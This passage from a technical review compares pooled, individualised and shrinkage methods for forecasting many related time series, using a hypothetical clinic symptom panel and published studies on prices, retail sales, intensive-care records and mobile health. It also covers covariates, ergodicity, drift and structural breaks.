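Random effects was best when its assumption of common slopes was true, but raised the error by 27% to 53% when the slopes differed widely. Empirical Bayes and the weighted averages never had a higher average error than individualised forecasts in these settings, though they had hardly any advantage by 100 periods. Individual weights did best for short, very different series, where they cut the error by 21%.

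### House prices and consumer prices

Pesaran and colleagues also compared the methods on their panels of 362 metropolitan areas and 187 consumer-price components. The house-price model predicts next quarter's real price change from this quarter's changes in the area, in areas within 100 miles, in the region and in the country. They made 128 forecasts for each area, from 1991 to 2023. The consumer-price model uses each component's inflation 1, 2 and 12 months earlier, a factor common to all components, and two interest-rate spreads. They made up to 599 monthly forecasts for each component, from 1973 to 2022.

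The table gives each method's average squared error relative to the individualised model, the share of series for which it beat that model, and the share for which it was the worst of the eight methods compared.

| Method | House prices: error | Beat individualised | Worst | Consumer prices: error | Beat individualised | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individualised | 1 | – | 57% | 1 | – | 44% |
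| Pooled | 0.920 | 61% | 16% | 0.878 | 44% | 40% |
| Fixed effects | 0.936 | 59% | 25% | 0.883 | 51% | 17% |
| Random effects | 0.924 | 62% | 0.3% | 0.880 | 51% | 0% |
| Empirical Bayes | 0.901 | 94% | 0.3% | 0.892 | 98% | 0% |
| Weighted average, common weight | 0.920 | 94% | 0% | 0.930 | 73% | 0% |
| Weighted average, individual weights | 0.921 | 94% | 0.6% | 0.897 | 97% | 0% |

Empirical Bayes reduced the average error of the consumer-price forecasts by 11%, almost as much as the 12% from pooling. It beat the individualised model for 98% of the components, while pooling did so for 44%. In tests on each component, pooling was significantly better than the individualised model for 35 components and significantly worse for 60. Empirical Bayes was significantly better for 134 and significantly worse for none. A statistical office that cares only about the average error could pool, but anyone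 responsible for a particular component would be safer with empirical Bayes.

Random-effects forecasts almost never ranked last, but this is weak evidence for the method. They were close to the pooled and fixed-effects forecasts, and one of those was probably slightly worse each time.

The gain from empirical Bayes depended on the values of the predictors. For house prices, it reduced the error by 12% when the predicted value was about one standard deviation from its usual level, but by less than 5% when it was close to that level. Near the usual level, empirical Bayes beat the individualised model in only 52% of areas.

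An equal-weight average of the pooled and individualised forecasts had an error of 0.878 for house prices, lower than any method in the table, and 0.895 for consumer prices. Equal weights do well when the history is near the break-even length and worse when it is much shorter or longer. In the symptom panel, they are ideal with eight days of history. With two days their excess error is 0.63, worse than pooling, and with 32 days it is 0.16, worse than the patient's own average. In the simulations with high heterogeneity and 100 periods, equal weights raised the error by 11%.

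The 2022 version of the paper adds a panel that is much harder to predict, the monthly returns of more than 23,000 US stocks. The predictors explain less than 1% of the variance for many of these stocks, so Pesaran and colleagues had little to gain from modelling differences between them. Pooled forecasts were more accurate than individualised ones. Shrinkage methods were among the few that beat a simple historical average for most stocks.

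### When a vague prior switches off the shrinkage

A hierarchical Bayesian model needs a prior distribution for the variance between series. Forecasters often choose a vague prior so that the estimate depends mainly on the data, but this can make forecasts less accurate. Pesaran and colleagues tried three such priors, with guesses of 1, 10 and 100 for the variance of each parameter. Compared with the individualised model, these reduced the average error by 9%, 6% and 2% respectively for house prices, and by 5%, 3% and 1% for consumer prices.

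The prior in these models acts like imaginary series added to the panel, one for each model parameter. The house-price model has five parameters, and five imaginary series with a variance of 100 contribute 500 to the sum of squared deviations of each parameter. If the real coefficients have a variance of about 0.1, which is plausible for effects of past price changes, all 362 real series together contribute only about 36. The estimated heterogeneity is then far too large, and the model hardly shrinks at all.

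Empirical Bayes avoids this problem because it estimates the variance from the panel. In both applications, it had a lower average error than all three hierarchical models. A hierarchical model can also avoid the problem if its prior guess is on the same scale as the coefficients. The forecaster can check this by fitting the model under several priors and comparing their errors on later data.

### Populations that are not bell-shaped

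Empirical and hierarchical Bayes methods usually assume that the parameters follow a normal distribution. Davis and Hector (2026), in *Heterogeneity-adaptive shrinkage estimation and inference for linear panel models*, object that this assumption gives a very low probability to a realistic pattern in which one group differs greatly from all the others, and that it leads to misleading uncertainty intervals for the groups' parameters.

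Suppose that 90% of the clinic's patients have a personal mean of 4.76 and the other 10% have one of 7.12. The population mean is still 5 and the variance still 0.5, so the shrinkage weight after eight days is still 0.5. Ordinary shrinkage therefore forecasts 6 for a patient who averages 7 over those days, although no patient has a personal mean near 6. Given the two groups' means and sizes, this patient has a 94% chance of belonging to the smaller group, and the best forecast is 6.98. For a patient who averages 5.5, ordinary shrinkage forecasts 5.25, but the best forecast is 4.80, below both the patient's own average and the population's.

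A forecaster does not know the groups in advance, but can estimate the distribution of parameters across people from a large panel. Song and colleagues look for the distribution that makes the observed panel most likely, without assuming its shape. They then estimate each person's parameters by averaging over that distribution, giving more weight to values that better fit the person's own data. In their model, people can differ in the intercept, the slope of one predictor, the noise variance and the persistence of the errors.

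They applied it to earnings in the Panel Study of Income Dynamics, a long-running US household survey. People differed considerably in all four respects, and those with higher intercepts tended to gain less from experience. The predictions had a lower mean squared error than those from models fitted to each person separately. That comparison does not show that the flexible distribution predicts better than a normal one, since shrinkage based on a normal distribution would probably have improved on separate models too.

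The method still assumes that errors are normal and that parameters are unrelated to the predictors. It is also harder to compute. A fixed grid of candidate values would grow exponentially with the number of parameters, so Song and colleagues use an algorithm that moves the candidate values as it runs. A simpler way to address the same objection is to sort the series into clusters and shrink within each cluster.

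### Patients far from the average

Even if the population is perfectly normal, shrinkage harms some of its members. A patient whose mean is d points from the population's gets a shrunk forecast with an excess error of

w² × 4/T + (1 − w)²d².

This exceeds the 4/T of the patient's own average when d² is larger than 1 + 4/T. At eight days, about 8% of patients meet that condition, with personal means more than 1.22 points from 5. At 32 days, about 13% meet it, though the harm to most of them is slight by then.

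Shrinkage greatly increases the error for a patient with a mean of 8. After eight days, the shrunk forecast averages 6.5 and has an excess error of 2.38, compared with 0.5 for the patient's own average. After 32 days, the excess errors are 0.44 and 0.125. Shrinkage makes such patients look less ill than they are, and they may be the ones the clinic worries about most. Pooling is still much worse for them, with an excess error of 9 however long the record.

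This harm was rare in the house-price and consumer-price panels. Empirical Bayes was significantly worse than the individualised model in 2 of the 362 metropolitan areas and for none of the price components. But with 60 observations per series, the individual estimates were fairly precise and received much of the weight. The risk is greater in a panel with a week of data per person.

Davis and Hector propose giving each group its own shrinkage weight, which depends on both how different the group is and how noisy its estimate is. Their estimator pulls each group's coefficients towards a weighted average of the groups. A group with a shrinkage weight of zero keeps its own estimates and has no influence on that average. They prove that, with the best weights, some borrowing always reduces the mean squared error, even when the groups are very different. In the symptom panel, for the patient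 with a mean of 8, the best weight on the patient's own average at eight days is 0.95, and the excess error is 0.47 instead of 0.5.

The best weight depends on the patient's true distance from the population mean, which the clinic can estimate only from the patient's own scores. A common way to choose shrinkage weights is to minimise Stein's unbiased risk estimate, a formula that estimates the mean squared error from the data. Davis and Hector show that in a common special case this method shrinks too much on average, and that it often does worse than no shrinkage. They replace the formula with a corrected estimate of the error, which did better in their simulations. Their results concern the accuracy of regression coefficients, so the gain for forecasts may be smaller.

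A clinic can also look for such patients directly. With eight days of data, the patients' averages should have a standard deviation of 1 around 5. Fewer than one patient in 700 would average 8 or higher by chance, so such an average in a panel of 100 suggests that the patient does not belong to the assumed population. The clinic then has good reason to rely on that patient's own record.

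## What do shared covariates add?

Shrinkage pulls every patient in the symptom panel towards the same number, 5. But the clinic also has each patient's age and diagnosis, a record of every dose change, and access to weather data. With this information, a pooled model can forecast a different score for each patient, even on the first day.

A panel can have three kinds of covariates. Fixed covariates, such as a patient's diagnosis or a product's category, differ between series but don't change over time. Varying covariates, such as dose, sleep or price, change over time, and each series has its own values. Common covariates also change over time but are the same for every series, such as public holidays or, for patients in one town, the weather.

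### Fixed covariates

A model that uses only one patient's record cannot learn the effect of age. Age has a single value throughout the record, so its effect looks the same as a higher or lower intercept. Estimating the effect requires comparing patients. *Zero-Shot Time Series Forecasting with Covariates via In-Context Learning* (2025) gives this as the reason its pretrained model, which reads one series at a time, cannot handle fixed covariates.

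Suppose the variance between the patients' means is 0.5, and age, diagnosis and an intake questionnaire together account for 60% of it. The remaining variance, called the residual heterogeneity, is 0.2. Adding these covariates to a pooled model lowers its expected error from 4.5 to 4.2 and raises the break-even length from 8 days to 4/0.2 = 20 days.

The covariates also improve partial pooling. The forecaster now pulls a patient's average towards the expected mean for someone with the same age, diagnosis and questionnaire score, and gives the patient's own average a weight of T/(T + 20). After eight days the excess error is 4/28 = 0.14, compared with 0.25 without the covariates. After 100 days the covariates hardly matter, as the excess error is 0.033 with them and 0.037 without.

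The clinic has only 100 patients from which to estimate the effects of fixed covariates, no matter how many days of data each patient has. With 30 days per patient, patients' averages vary around the regression with variance 0.2 + 4/30 = 0.33, and each coefficient adds at least 0.33/100 to the error for a new patient. Five coefficients add about 0.02, but fifty would add at least 0.17, which is over half of the 0.3 by which the covariates reduce the error.

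Sixty per cent is probably generous for age and diagnosis alone. The most informative fixed covariate is often an early measurement of the outcome. *Modeling Short-Term Symptom Changes and Behavioral Subtypes of Depression and Anxiety* used smartphone data to predict how people's symptoms would change over two weeks, and the predictions were much worse without the severity scores from the start of the period. Those scores probably help partly because of regression to the mean, since someone with an unusually high first score tends to score lower the next time.

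### Forecasts for new people

For a new patient, a clinic has only fixed covariates to forecast from. *From population norms to personalized trajectories* (2026) deals with this situation in forecasting cognitive decline. Its model predicts a person's first score on a word-recall test from 24 features, including age, education and past strokes, and then monitors the person's own record against that prediction.

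*EvoBench* (2026) measured the benefit for river basins, where a basin without a gauge is the equivalent of a new patient. It sorted the basins into six clusters by their physical attributes and kept each cluster out of training in turn. This is a hard test because every unseen basin is of a type missing from the training data. The accuracy score is 1 for a perfect forecast and 0 for one no better than predicting the basin's average. An ordinary recurrent neural network scored 0.674 on basins in its training data and 0.484 on unseen ones. A version designed around the basins' fixed attributes did worse on known basins (0.633) but better on unseen ones (0.529).

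A label that identifies the series is also a fixed covariate, but like the students' identities in the phone study, it does not help forecast a new series. In *SSM-CGM* (2025), a neural network that forecasts blood glucose, the participant's identity had an importance of 0.47 among the fixed inputs, compared with 0.26 for the variability of the participant's glucose and 0.04 for age. These figures describe how the network weights its inputs, not how much each one reduces the error, but they suggest that a variable like age misses most of what distinguishes these people.

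Iyer and Dabbeeru (2026), in *Forecasting Retail Sales at Every Grain*, show a risk of giving a pooled model item labels. They trained LightGBM, which adds up many small decision trees, on the pooled sales of a shop's items but left out a fifth of the items, then had it forecast those from their recent sales. With the item label as an input, its scaled error on the left-out items was 0.058 to 0.311 higher, depending on the data set, than when it had trained on them, and it forecast as little as 66% of actual sales. Without the label, the error was only 0.002 to 0.061 higher. But on all five data sets, the version without the label was less accurate for items in its training data.

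When every series has a reasonable history, fixed covariates add little. *UniCA* (2025) added them to two pretrained models. On a varied retail data set, they reduced the average error of Google's TimesFM from 0.672 to 0.655. On M5, a data set of daily Walmart sales, the error of Amazon's Chronos-Bolt fell from 0.625 to 0.613, while that of TimesFM rose from 0.609 to 0.613. A product category mostly indicates a series' usual level, which its recent values already show.

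### Rare events

Suppose each of the 100 patients has changed dose once, and the clinic wants to forecast scores for the evening after a change. Each patient's own record contains one such evening. The difference between that evening's score and the patient's usual level is an estimate of the effect of the change. Its variance is about 4, the variance of a single day's fluctuation, and another year of ordinary evenings would not reduce it.

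The average gap over 100 patients has a variance of 4/100 = 0.04. Using it as the estimate for one patient adds error from the difference between that patient's true effect and the average effect. If the true effects have a variance of 1, the expected squared error is 1.04, about a quarter of the error of the patient's own estimate. The break-even length here is measured in dose changes instead of days. A patient needs about four before the individual estimate is as good, which could take years. After one dose change, shrinkage gives the patient's own estimate a weight of 1/(1 + 4) = 0.2 and has an expected squared error of about 0.8.

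The formula for individual estimation error gives the same answer. For a predictor that equals 1 on one evening and 0 on all others, h is 4T on the evening of the next event, so the added error h/T is 4 for any T. The individualised forecast repeats the score from the last dose change, including that evening's noise. For patients who have never changed dose, an individualised model has no estimate.

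Pooling works less well for rare values of a shared covariate. Suppose the record includes a single day of extreme heat, and all 100 patients have a score for it. If their fluctuations were independent, the estimated effect of the heat would again have a variance of 0.04. But something else may have affected everyone that day. If shared influences account for 0.2 of the daily variance of 4, the estimate has a variance of 0.2 + 3.8/100 ≈ 0.24. Adding patients cannot reduce this below 0.2, but more hot days could. Dose changes avoid this problem as long as they fall on different dates.

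### Gains in practice

The clearest gains in recent studies come from covariates that vary over time. *fev-bench* (2025) compared two pretrained models with and without such covariates on 42 forecasting tasks. Its skill score is the percentage by which a model's error falls below that of a simple baseline. Covariates raised Chronos-2's score from 40.9% to 47.0% and TabPFN-TS's from 34.1% to 42.5%. On 35 tasks with several related series, using the past values of the other series raised Chronos-2's score only from 54.4% to 55.0%.

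In retail, prices and promotions matter most. Iyer and Dabbeeru took two pooled models and, at forecast time, replaced the planned prices and promotions with a plan that had no price changes or promotions. The error for individual items in individual shops rose on all nine data sets, by about 40% for 55 breakfast products but by less than 3% on M5. Holidays, events and paydays changed the error by at most 0.019 on any data set. These figures overstate how much the plan helps, because a model trained without prices would have learned to rely more on its other inputs.

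*TimeHF 2.0* (2026) compared its full retail model with a version that had no structured covariates. On daily sales, the full model improved on an older forecasting system by 19.4%, and the version without structured covariates improved on it by 17.3%. Removing these covariates reduced the improvement more than removing text descriptions or data from other regions did, but most of the improvement remained.

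Shared covariates help more when they vary often. *A Benchmark for Electrical Load Forecasting Across Grid Levels* (2026) found that a neural network with weather and calendar data beat the same network without them on all three data sets. The gain was large on two, where customers' solar panels strongly affect grid demand. Weather changes every day, so a year of data contains many examples of its effect.

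An extra covariate can also make forecasts worse. *Forecasting Commencing Enrolments Under Data Sparsity* (2026) used only short histories of student numbers. For domestic students, a purpose-built index improved the forecasts of the Chronos-Bolt models but worsened those of TimesFM and ARIMAX, a classical model with one coefficient for each covariate. ARIMAX estimates that coefficient from the same short history, which probably explains why its forecasts got worse. Pooling gives a forecaster more data for such estimates. *Automobile demand forecasting* (Nahrendorf, Minner and colleagues, 2025) pooled the sparse sales records of a German carmaker's many variants and found that data on customers' online behaviour considerably improved the most detailed forecasts.

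### When a covariate works differently between and within people

*To center or not to center?* (Hamaker and Grasman, 2015) uses a well-known example from psychology. People make more mistakes when they type faster than usual, but those who type fast on average are more practised and make fewer mistakes than slow typists. The slope of mistakes on typing speed is therefore positive within people and negative between them.

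Suppose typists' average speeds have a standard deviation of 15 words per minute, and each typist's speed varies around that average with a standard deviation of 5. Mistakes per page rise by 0.1 for each extra word per minute within a person and fall by 0.1 between people. A pooled regression with one intercept and one slope estimates a mixture of the two slopes, weighted by the variance of speed at each level:

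(225 × (−0.1) + 25 × 0.1)/250 = −0.08.

When a typist speeds up by 10 words per minute, the pooled model forecasts 0.8 fewer mistakes, but the typist actually makes one more. The model would therefore mislead anyone who used it to advise a typist. However, its slope of −0.08 is the best one for forecasting the mistakes of an unfamiliar typist whose speed the forecaster has observed only once, because a high speed is mainly a sign of practice.

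In this example the typists' intercepts differ, and the intercept falls by 0.2 for each extra word per minute of average speed. This is correlated heterogeneity, because a parameter is related to the predictor. It also occurs in a clinic if doctors prescribe higher doses to patients with worse symptoms. Symptom scores are then higher among patients on high doses, even if raising a patient's dose always lowers that patient's score.

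The table compares four pooled forecasts of a typist's mistakes, assuming that the slopes are known and that typists with the same average speed do not differ.

| Inputs to the pooled model | Excess error |
|---|---|
| Current speed, with the within-person slope of 0.1 | 9 |
| Deviation from the typist's own average speed | 2.25 |
| Current speed, with the mixed slope of −0.08 | 0.9 |
| Average speed and deviation from it, each with its own slope | 0 |

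The slope that correctly describes each person gives the worst forecasts when the model uses the same intercept for everyone. The mixed slope does much better because it also captures some of the differences between people.

The problem also occurs outside typing. *Person, Population, Mechanism. Three Main Branches of Psychological Science* (Lundh, 2023) cites an analysis of six samples in which fear and avoidance were positively correlated across people in every sample. Within individuals, the correlation varied widely, and for a few people it was negative. Agreement between the two levels is part of what psychologists call ergodicity.

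A model that predicts a series from its own past always has this problem. Hamaker and Grasman point out that the slope between people is essentially 1, because someone who averages two points above others does so yesterday as well as today. The pooled autoregression for the symptom panel averages this slope of 1 and a within-person slope of 0, with weights in the ratio 0.5 to 4, which gives the 0.11 found earlier. Pesaran and colleagues also note that heterogeneity is always correlated with the predictors in panels of this kind.

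### Centring on each person's mean

The usual remedy is to split the covariate into two inputs, the person's own mean and the deviation from it:

yᵢₜ = α + β_B x̄ᵢ + β_W (xᵢₜ − x̄ᵢ) + uᵢₜ.

Here x̄ᵢ is person i's average of the covariate, β_B is the slope between people, β_W is the slope within a person, and uᵢₜ contains everything else. Using the deviation in place of the raw value is called centring. A forecaster who centres should keep the person's mean as a separate input, or give each person an intercept. Otherwise the model loses the information about differences between people, as in the second row of the table. The mean must use only days before the forecast.

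Hamaker and Grasman tested centring on simulated data for 100 people with 20 observations each. The true slope was 0.3 within people and 1 between them. Multilevel models with a separate, partially pooled intercept for each person estimated the within-person slope as 0.30 with centring and between 0.32 and 0.49 without it. A regression with one intercept would give about 0.65, so separate intercepts remove much of the mixing of within-person and between-person slopes, but not always all of it.

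Centring works badly when the covariate is the previous value of the series and the series is short. Each person's mean is estimated from the same scores that the model is fitted to explain. A high score today raises the mean, which lowers yesterday's deviation from it, creating a spurious negative relation between the two days. In simulations with a true slope of 0.3, the centred estimate was too low by 0.07 with 20 observations per person, 0.027 with 50 and 0.013 with 100. More people did not reduce the bias. With 20 observations each, the 95% confidence intervals contained the true average slope in 76% of simulations with 20 people but only 20% with 100 people, because the larger sample gave narrower intervals around the wrong value. Without centring, the same model's estimate was never off by more than 0.006.

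This bias matters less to a forecaster than to a psychologist who wants to know how long moods last. In the symptom panel, a slope that is wrong by 0.07 adds about 0.07² × 4 = 0.02 to the squared error, while the noise in a patient's 20-day average adds about 0.2.

With other covariates, short series affect the slope between people, because a person's observed mean is only an estimate of their true mean. In the same simulations, the slope between people was about 0.965 instead of 1. By the same arithmetic, it would be 0.86 with 4 observations per person and 0.65 with one, which is the mixed slope of the plain pooled regression. These lower slopes are correct for people with records that short. A forecaster who estimates the slope from patients with long records and applies it to new patients will give too much weight to their first few observations.

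## What happens when the series change over time?

Individualised forecasting relies on a person's future resembling their past, while pooled forecasting relies on other people resembling that person. So far, the patients in the symptom panel have had fixed personal means, so a longer record always improved the individualised forecast. Real patients recover, relapse, change medication and tire of the questionnaire, and after such changes last spring's scores may predict next week's poorly.

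### Ergodicity

Psychologists discuss both assumptions under the name ergodicity, which Peter Molenaar brought into the field from physics. A process is ergodic if many people measured once give the same statistics as one person measured many times. *Studying Behaviour Change Mechanisms under Complexity* (Heino, Knittle and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with a spreadsheet that has 100 people as rows and 100 occasions as columns. In an ergodic process, the average of any column equals the average of any row. If smoking were ergodic and 20% of a population smoked, everyone would be a smoker for 20% of their life.

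For normally distributed processes, Molenaar (2015), in *On the Relation between Person-Oriented and Subject-Specific Approaches*, gives two conditions:

- Stationarity: each person's process is stationary, which rules out regular cycles as well as trends.
- Homogeneity: every person follows exactly the same dynamic model.

If either condition fails, results about differences between people need not hold for changes within a person. For example, fast typists make fewer mistakes than slow ones, but a typist makes more mistakes when speeding up. Learning, habituation and development all involve growth or decline, so Molenaar concludes that researchers must study them person by person before generalising.

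The symptom panel fails the homogeneity condition because the patients' means differ. The variance of scores across patients on a single evening is 4.5, while the variance of one patient's scores over time is 4. The gap can be much larger in real data. Lundh cites an analysis of six samples that found variances up to four times larger in individuals than in groups.

Forecasting does not require ergodicity, however. A pooled model is wrong for nearly every patient in the panel, but it still forecasts better on average for the first eight days. When the series are not stationary, the individualised model that Molenaar's argument favours forecasts less well, and other people's data may then help if everyone changes together. Hamaker and Schuurman (2025), in *Ergodicity in psychology*, add that a process can be roughly stationary over one period but not over a longer one, so the better choice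 of model also depends on how much history the forecaster uses.

### A drift that everyone shares

Suppose a long winter or a flu season moves all the patients' scores up and down together:

yᵢₜ = μᵢ + dₜ + εᵢₜ.

The common drift dₜ changes each day by a random amount with mean zero and variance q. This random walk suits periods of weeks or months but not longer, because its spread keeps growing while the scores must stay between 0 and 10. Over 50 days, the drift typically moves the scores by 1.2 points with q = 0.03 and by 2.4 points with q = 0.12.

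Each patient has T = 50 days of scores, there are very many patients, and the clinic wants to forecast day 51. It could average the patient's own last k scores, which gives an excess error of

4/k + q(k + 1)(2k + 1)/(6k).

The first term is the noise in the average, and the second is the drift since the days in the window. A longer window reduces the noise but includes older scores. The best length is about √(12/q), which is 20 days for the slower drift and 10 days for the faster one.

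The clinic could instead use the group's average score on day 50. That average includes all the drift except the last day's step but ignores the patient's own mean, so the excess error is 0.5 + q.

The third option is to add the patient's usual distance from the group to the latest group average:

ȳ_T + the average over all 50 days of (yᵢₜ − ȳₜ),

where ȳₜ is the group's average on day t. Subtracting the group average removes the drift from the patient's record. The remaining series has a constant mean, so all 50 days are useful again, and the excess error is q + 4/T.

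| Forecast | No drift | q = 0.03 | q = 0.12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the patient's own 50 days | 0.08 | 0.60 | 2.14 |
| Best recent window of the patient's own days | 0.08 | 0.42 | 0.86 |
| Latest group average | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.62 |
| Latest group average plus the patient's own deviation | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.20 |

With the faster drift, the latest group average beats every window of the patient's own data. A longer record would not change that, because the extra scores would be too old to use. Once q exceeds about 0.05, there is no break-even length. The combined forecast is better than both the group average and the patient's own data at either speed. Shrinking the patient's deviation with the usual weight of T/(T + 8) lowers the combined forecast's error slightly further, to 0.10 and 0.19.

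These figures assume a very large group. With 100 patients, the noise in one evening's group average adds about 0.04 to the error of both forecasts that use it.

### When each patient drifts alone

Now suppose each patient drifts independently, with the same variance per day. One patient is recovering while another is relapsing, and the changes cancel out in the group average, which stays near 5. The latest group average therefore doesn't show where a particular patient has moved. By day 51 its excess error is about 2.0 for the slower drift and 6.6 for the faster one, because the patients have spread further apart.

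Adding the patient's long-run deviation no longer works well either. Subtracting a constant group average leaves the drift in the record, so the error is the same as for the patient's own 50-day average, 0.60 or 2.14. The recent window's error is still 0.42 or 0.86, which is now the lowest of the four forecasts.

The other patients are still useful for choosing the window length, because their scores show how fast people typically drift. One patient's 50 noisy scores are a poor basis for choosing between 10 and 20 days, but the clinic can compare how well each length predicts later scores across all 100 patients and use the better one for everybody.

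The group average also shows which kind of drift is present. Over 50 days, a common drift with q = 0.03 typically moves the average by 1.2 points, while separate drifts of the same size in 100 patients typically move it by 0.12.

Common and personal drift can occur together. If the common drift has a variance of 0.12 per day and each personal drift has a variance of 0.03, a forecast from the patient's own scores alone has an excess error of 0.97 with the best window. If the clinic instead subtracts the group average from each day's score, averages the last 20 differences, and adds the result to the latest group average, the excess error falls to about 0.54.

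### How stable are people's habits?

Tomkins, Klasnja and Murphy (2018) tested for changes over time in an early study of pooling in mobile health, *Personalizing Intervention Probabilities By Pooling*. They had step counts from 36 people in a physical-activity programme, with about 30 usable days each. They wanted to predict how many sedentary periods a person would have between 3 pm and 9 pm, so that an app could spread a limited number of prompts over those periods. They divided each person's record into windows, fitted a regression to each window, and compared the fit with that of a single regression for the whole record.

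With one-day windows, most people appeared to change from day to day, but this is weak evidence because a regression with several coefficients can fit a single day exactly. With five-day windows, the separate regressions were roughly equivalent to the single one, which suggests that habits were fairly steady within the month, but a month is too short to reveal slower changes.

The two methods that combined population and personal data had the lowest errors overall. One averaged a population model and a personal model, weighting them equally at first and giving the personal model more weight as days accumulated. The other estimated how similar the participants were to one another. In a person's first days of participation, this second method's error was 14% lower than that of a purely personal model with three-day windows, and 9% lower with five-day windows. Longer windows made the personal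 models more accurate and the pooled ones less accurate.

A follow-up paper, *IntelligentPooling* (Tomkins, Liao and colleagues, 2020), added change over time to the model. It models each person's response to a prompt as the sum of a population effect, a personal effect and an effect of time in the study. The time effect is the same for everyone who has been in the study for the same length of time, so it represents a common drift that starts when each person enrols.

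They tested it on simulated users who joined in six weekly cohorts, stayed for ten weeks, and began to respond badly to prompts in their seventh week. A good method should learn to stop prompting. The table shows how often each method still sent a prompt in a user's tenth week.

| Method | First cohort | Last cohort |
|---|---|---|
| Separate model for each user | 76% | 59% |
| One model for all users | 62% | 44% |
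| Population, personal and time effects | 30% | 6% |

The last cohort gained most because the model had already seen earlier users lose interest. But the simulated users all lost interest on the same schedule, as the time effect assumes. The gain would be smaller if people lost interest at different speeds.

Trial designers must also decide how often to update such a model. *Practical considerations when designing an online learning algorithm* (Gonzalez, Abbott and colleagues, 2025) describes an app that reminds people with high blood pressure about salt when they arrive at a grocery store or restaurant. The app's model has population and individual parameters. The team thought behaviour might change from month to month, but each person would give only two to four data points a week, and refitting took a lot of resources. They chose to update the model two and four months after a person joined.

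### How far back to look

A rolling window gives its days equal weight and ignores everything earlier. Exponential smoothing reduces the weight by a constant factor for each day further back. *Quantitative Methods in Finance* (2026) describes every estimate of a changing level, including these two, as a weighted average of the observations, with methods differing only in the weights. It also warns that some estimators use observations from after the date being estimated. These suit historical description, but a forecaster must use only past observations.

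For a patient who drifts alone with q = 0.03, the best exponential weights put 8% of the total on the newest score and reduce the excess error from 0.42 to 0.36. With q = 0.12, they put 16% on the newest score and reduce the excess error from 0.86 to 0.76. So the shape of the weights matters much less than how quickly they fall.

*Fast Rates for Nonstationary Weighted Risk Minimization* (Brock and Nagler, 2026) proves a general version of the trade-off that also covers neural networks. Apart from a constant factor, the excess error is at most the sum of a learning error and a drift error. The learning error falls as the effective sample size rises. The effective sample size, 1 divided by the sum of the squared weights, is k for a window of k days and 23 for the best exponential weights at q = 0.03. The drift error depends only on the weights and on how the process has changed.

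A model with more parameters has a larger learning error, so it needs a longer window, which includes older data. In the symptom panel, a model with four parameters instead of one would need a window roughly twice as long and would have about twice the excess error. When the change is shared across patients, pooling can avoid this problem, because a hundred patients supply 100 new scores every evening and a pooled model can learn from plenty of recent data.

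The best window for economic series can be long. *Forecasting under Long Memory and Nonstationarity* (2019) compared rolling windows of 60 to 360 months for monthly inflation. Accuracy improved strongly as the window grew from 60 to 120 months, and windows of 120 to 240 months worked best. Pesaran and colleagues fitted their consumer-price models to the latest 60 months, so part of their gain from pooling may come from a window too short for the individualised models.

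Forecasters can also use the data to choose the window. *Adaptive Window Selection for Financial Risk Forecasting* (2026) compares each candidate window with all the shorter ones and picks the longest in which any shift is negligible. *Rolling Window Selection in FAR Models with Structural Instabilities* (2026) uses a long pilot window to estimate the error that shorter windows would have at the forecast date. Its models use factors, which are summaries of many series, and errors in estimating the factors also affect the choice of window.

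Differencing, another common treatment for drift, models the change from one day to the next instead of the level. The simplest version forecasts no change and repeats the last score. In the symptom panel this has an excess error of 4 + q, because the forecast includes all of the last day's noise. Repeating the last score is better than averaging two or more days only if q is more than twice the noise variance, or 8 in this panel. That may be true of a patient's body weight, which a good scale measures precisely, but probably not of a mood rating.

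A pooled regression on the differences can correct much of this. After an unusually high score, the next change is usually downwards, and the regression learns this pattern from all the patients. In the symptom panel, a regression on one past change has a slope of about −0.5, so its forecast is roughly the average of the patient's last two scores. Given more past changes, it learns to average over more days. A pooled model can therefore learn from all the patients how to weight each patient's own recent scores, even if those scores drift independently of other patients' scores.

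### Sudden breaks

A change of medication can move a patient's mean in a day. Let the shift be Δ points and let it have happened m days ago. A window of k days that reaches back past the shift has an excess error of

4/k + Δ²(1 − m/k)²,

where 1 − m/k is the share of the window from before the shift. Brock and Nagler's bound for a break has the same form. The table applies it to a patient with 50 days of scores whose mean shifted 10 days ago.

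| Size of the shift | Last 10 days only | All 50 days | Best window |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 points | 0.40 | 0.24 | 0.24 (50 days) |
| 1 point | 0.40 | 0.72 | 0.36 (12 days) |
| 2 points | 0.40 | 2.64 | 0.40 (11 days) |

After a small shift, the clinic does better to keep the outdated scores from 40 days, because they reduce the error from noise by more than the error they add. After a large shift, it should discard nearly all of them. The clinic rarely knows the size of the shift and may not know its date. One patient's scores on consecutive days differ by about 2.8 points through noise alone, so a shift of 2 points takes a while to notice.

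A break that affects everyone is much easier to see. If the clinic rewords its questionnaire and all the scores suddenly rise by 2 points, so does the average of 100 patients, which noise alone typically changes by less than 0.3.

A clinic can look for the reason behind a break in a single patient's series. In *Transitions and resilience in ecological momentary assessment*, people reported their emotions and daily events for 60 days, and non-stationarity in a person's ratings was related to a transition from one pattern to another. The study recommends combining the ratings with information about the person's circumstances, which could also help a forecaster date the change.

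### When a pooled model goes out of date

A pooled model can fail for all its series at once. Nestor, McDermott and colleagues demonstrated this in *Feature Robustness in Non-stationary Health Records* (2019), using 21,877 intensive-care stays at a Boston hospital. Their models used the first 24 hours of each stay to predict whether the patient would die in intensive care. In 2008 the hospital replaced its record system, which changed the code for every measurement. Heart rate, for example, went from item 211 to item 220045.

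They measured accuracy as the probability that a model gives a higher risk to a patient who died than to one who survived, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. They tested the models on each year after training them on all the earlier years. The table gives the largest fall in accuracy from the first test year to any later one, both with the original codes and after clinical experts grouped the 181 measurements into 68 concepts common to both systems.

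| Model | Original codes | Grouped by experts |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.13 | 0.01 |
| Random forest | 0.29 | 0.06 |
| Recurrent network (LSTM) | 0.22 | 0.13 |
| Recurrent network that models missing values (GRU-D) | 0.18 | 0.07 |

Nestor and colleagues retrained their models every year, but most of those using the original codes did not recover quickly. They also tried training on the previous year alone, but with the grouped measurements, most models had the highest and steadiest accuracy when trained on the full history. The patients' illnesses had probably changed much less than the way the hospital recorded them, so once the inputs were consistent, there was little reason to discard old data.

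Nestor and colleagues' random forest with the original codes scored 0.82 when they mixed all the years at random, which hid the problem. It averaged 0.76 when it had to predict later years.

Some pooled models also struggle when a series moves to a new level. Ahmadi, Zareipour and Leung (2025), in *Globalization for Scalable Short-term Load Forecasting*, point out that decision trees forecast by averaging outcomes from the training data, so they cannot forecast a value outside the range of that data. Linear regressions and neural networks can. Pooled tree-based models still consistently beat individualised ones on electricity demand in Alberta, perhaps partly because a level that is new for one site has often already occurred at another.

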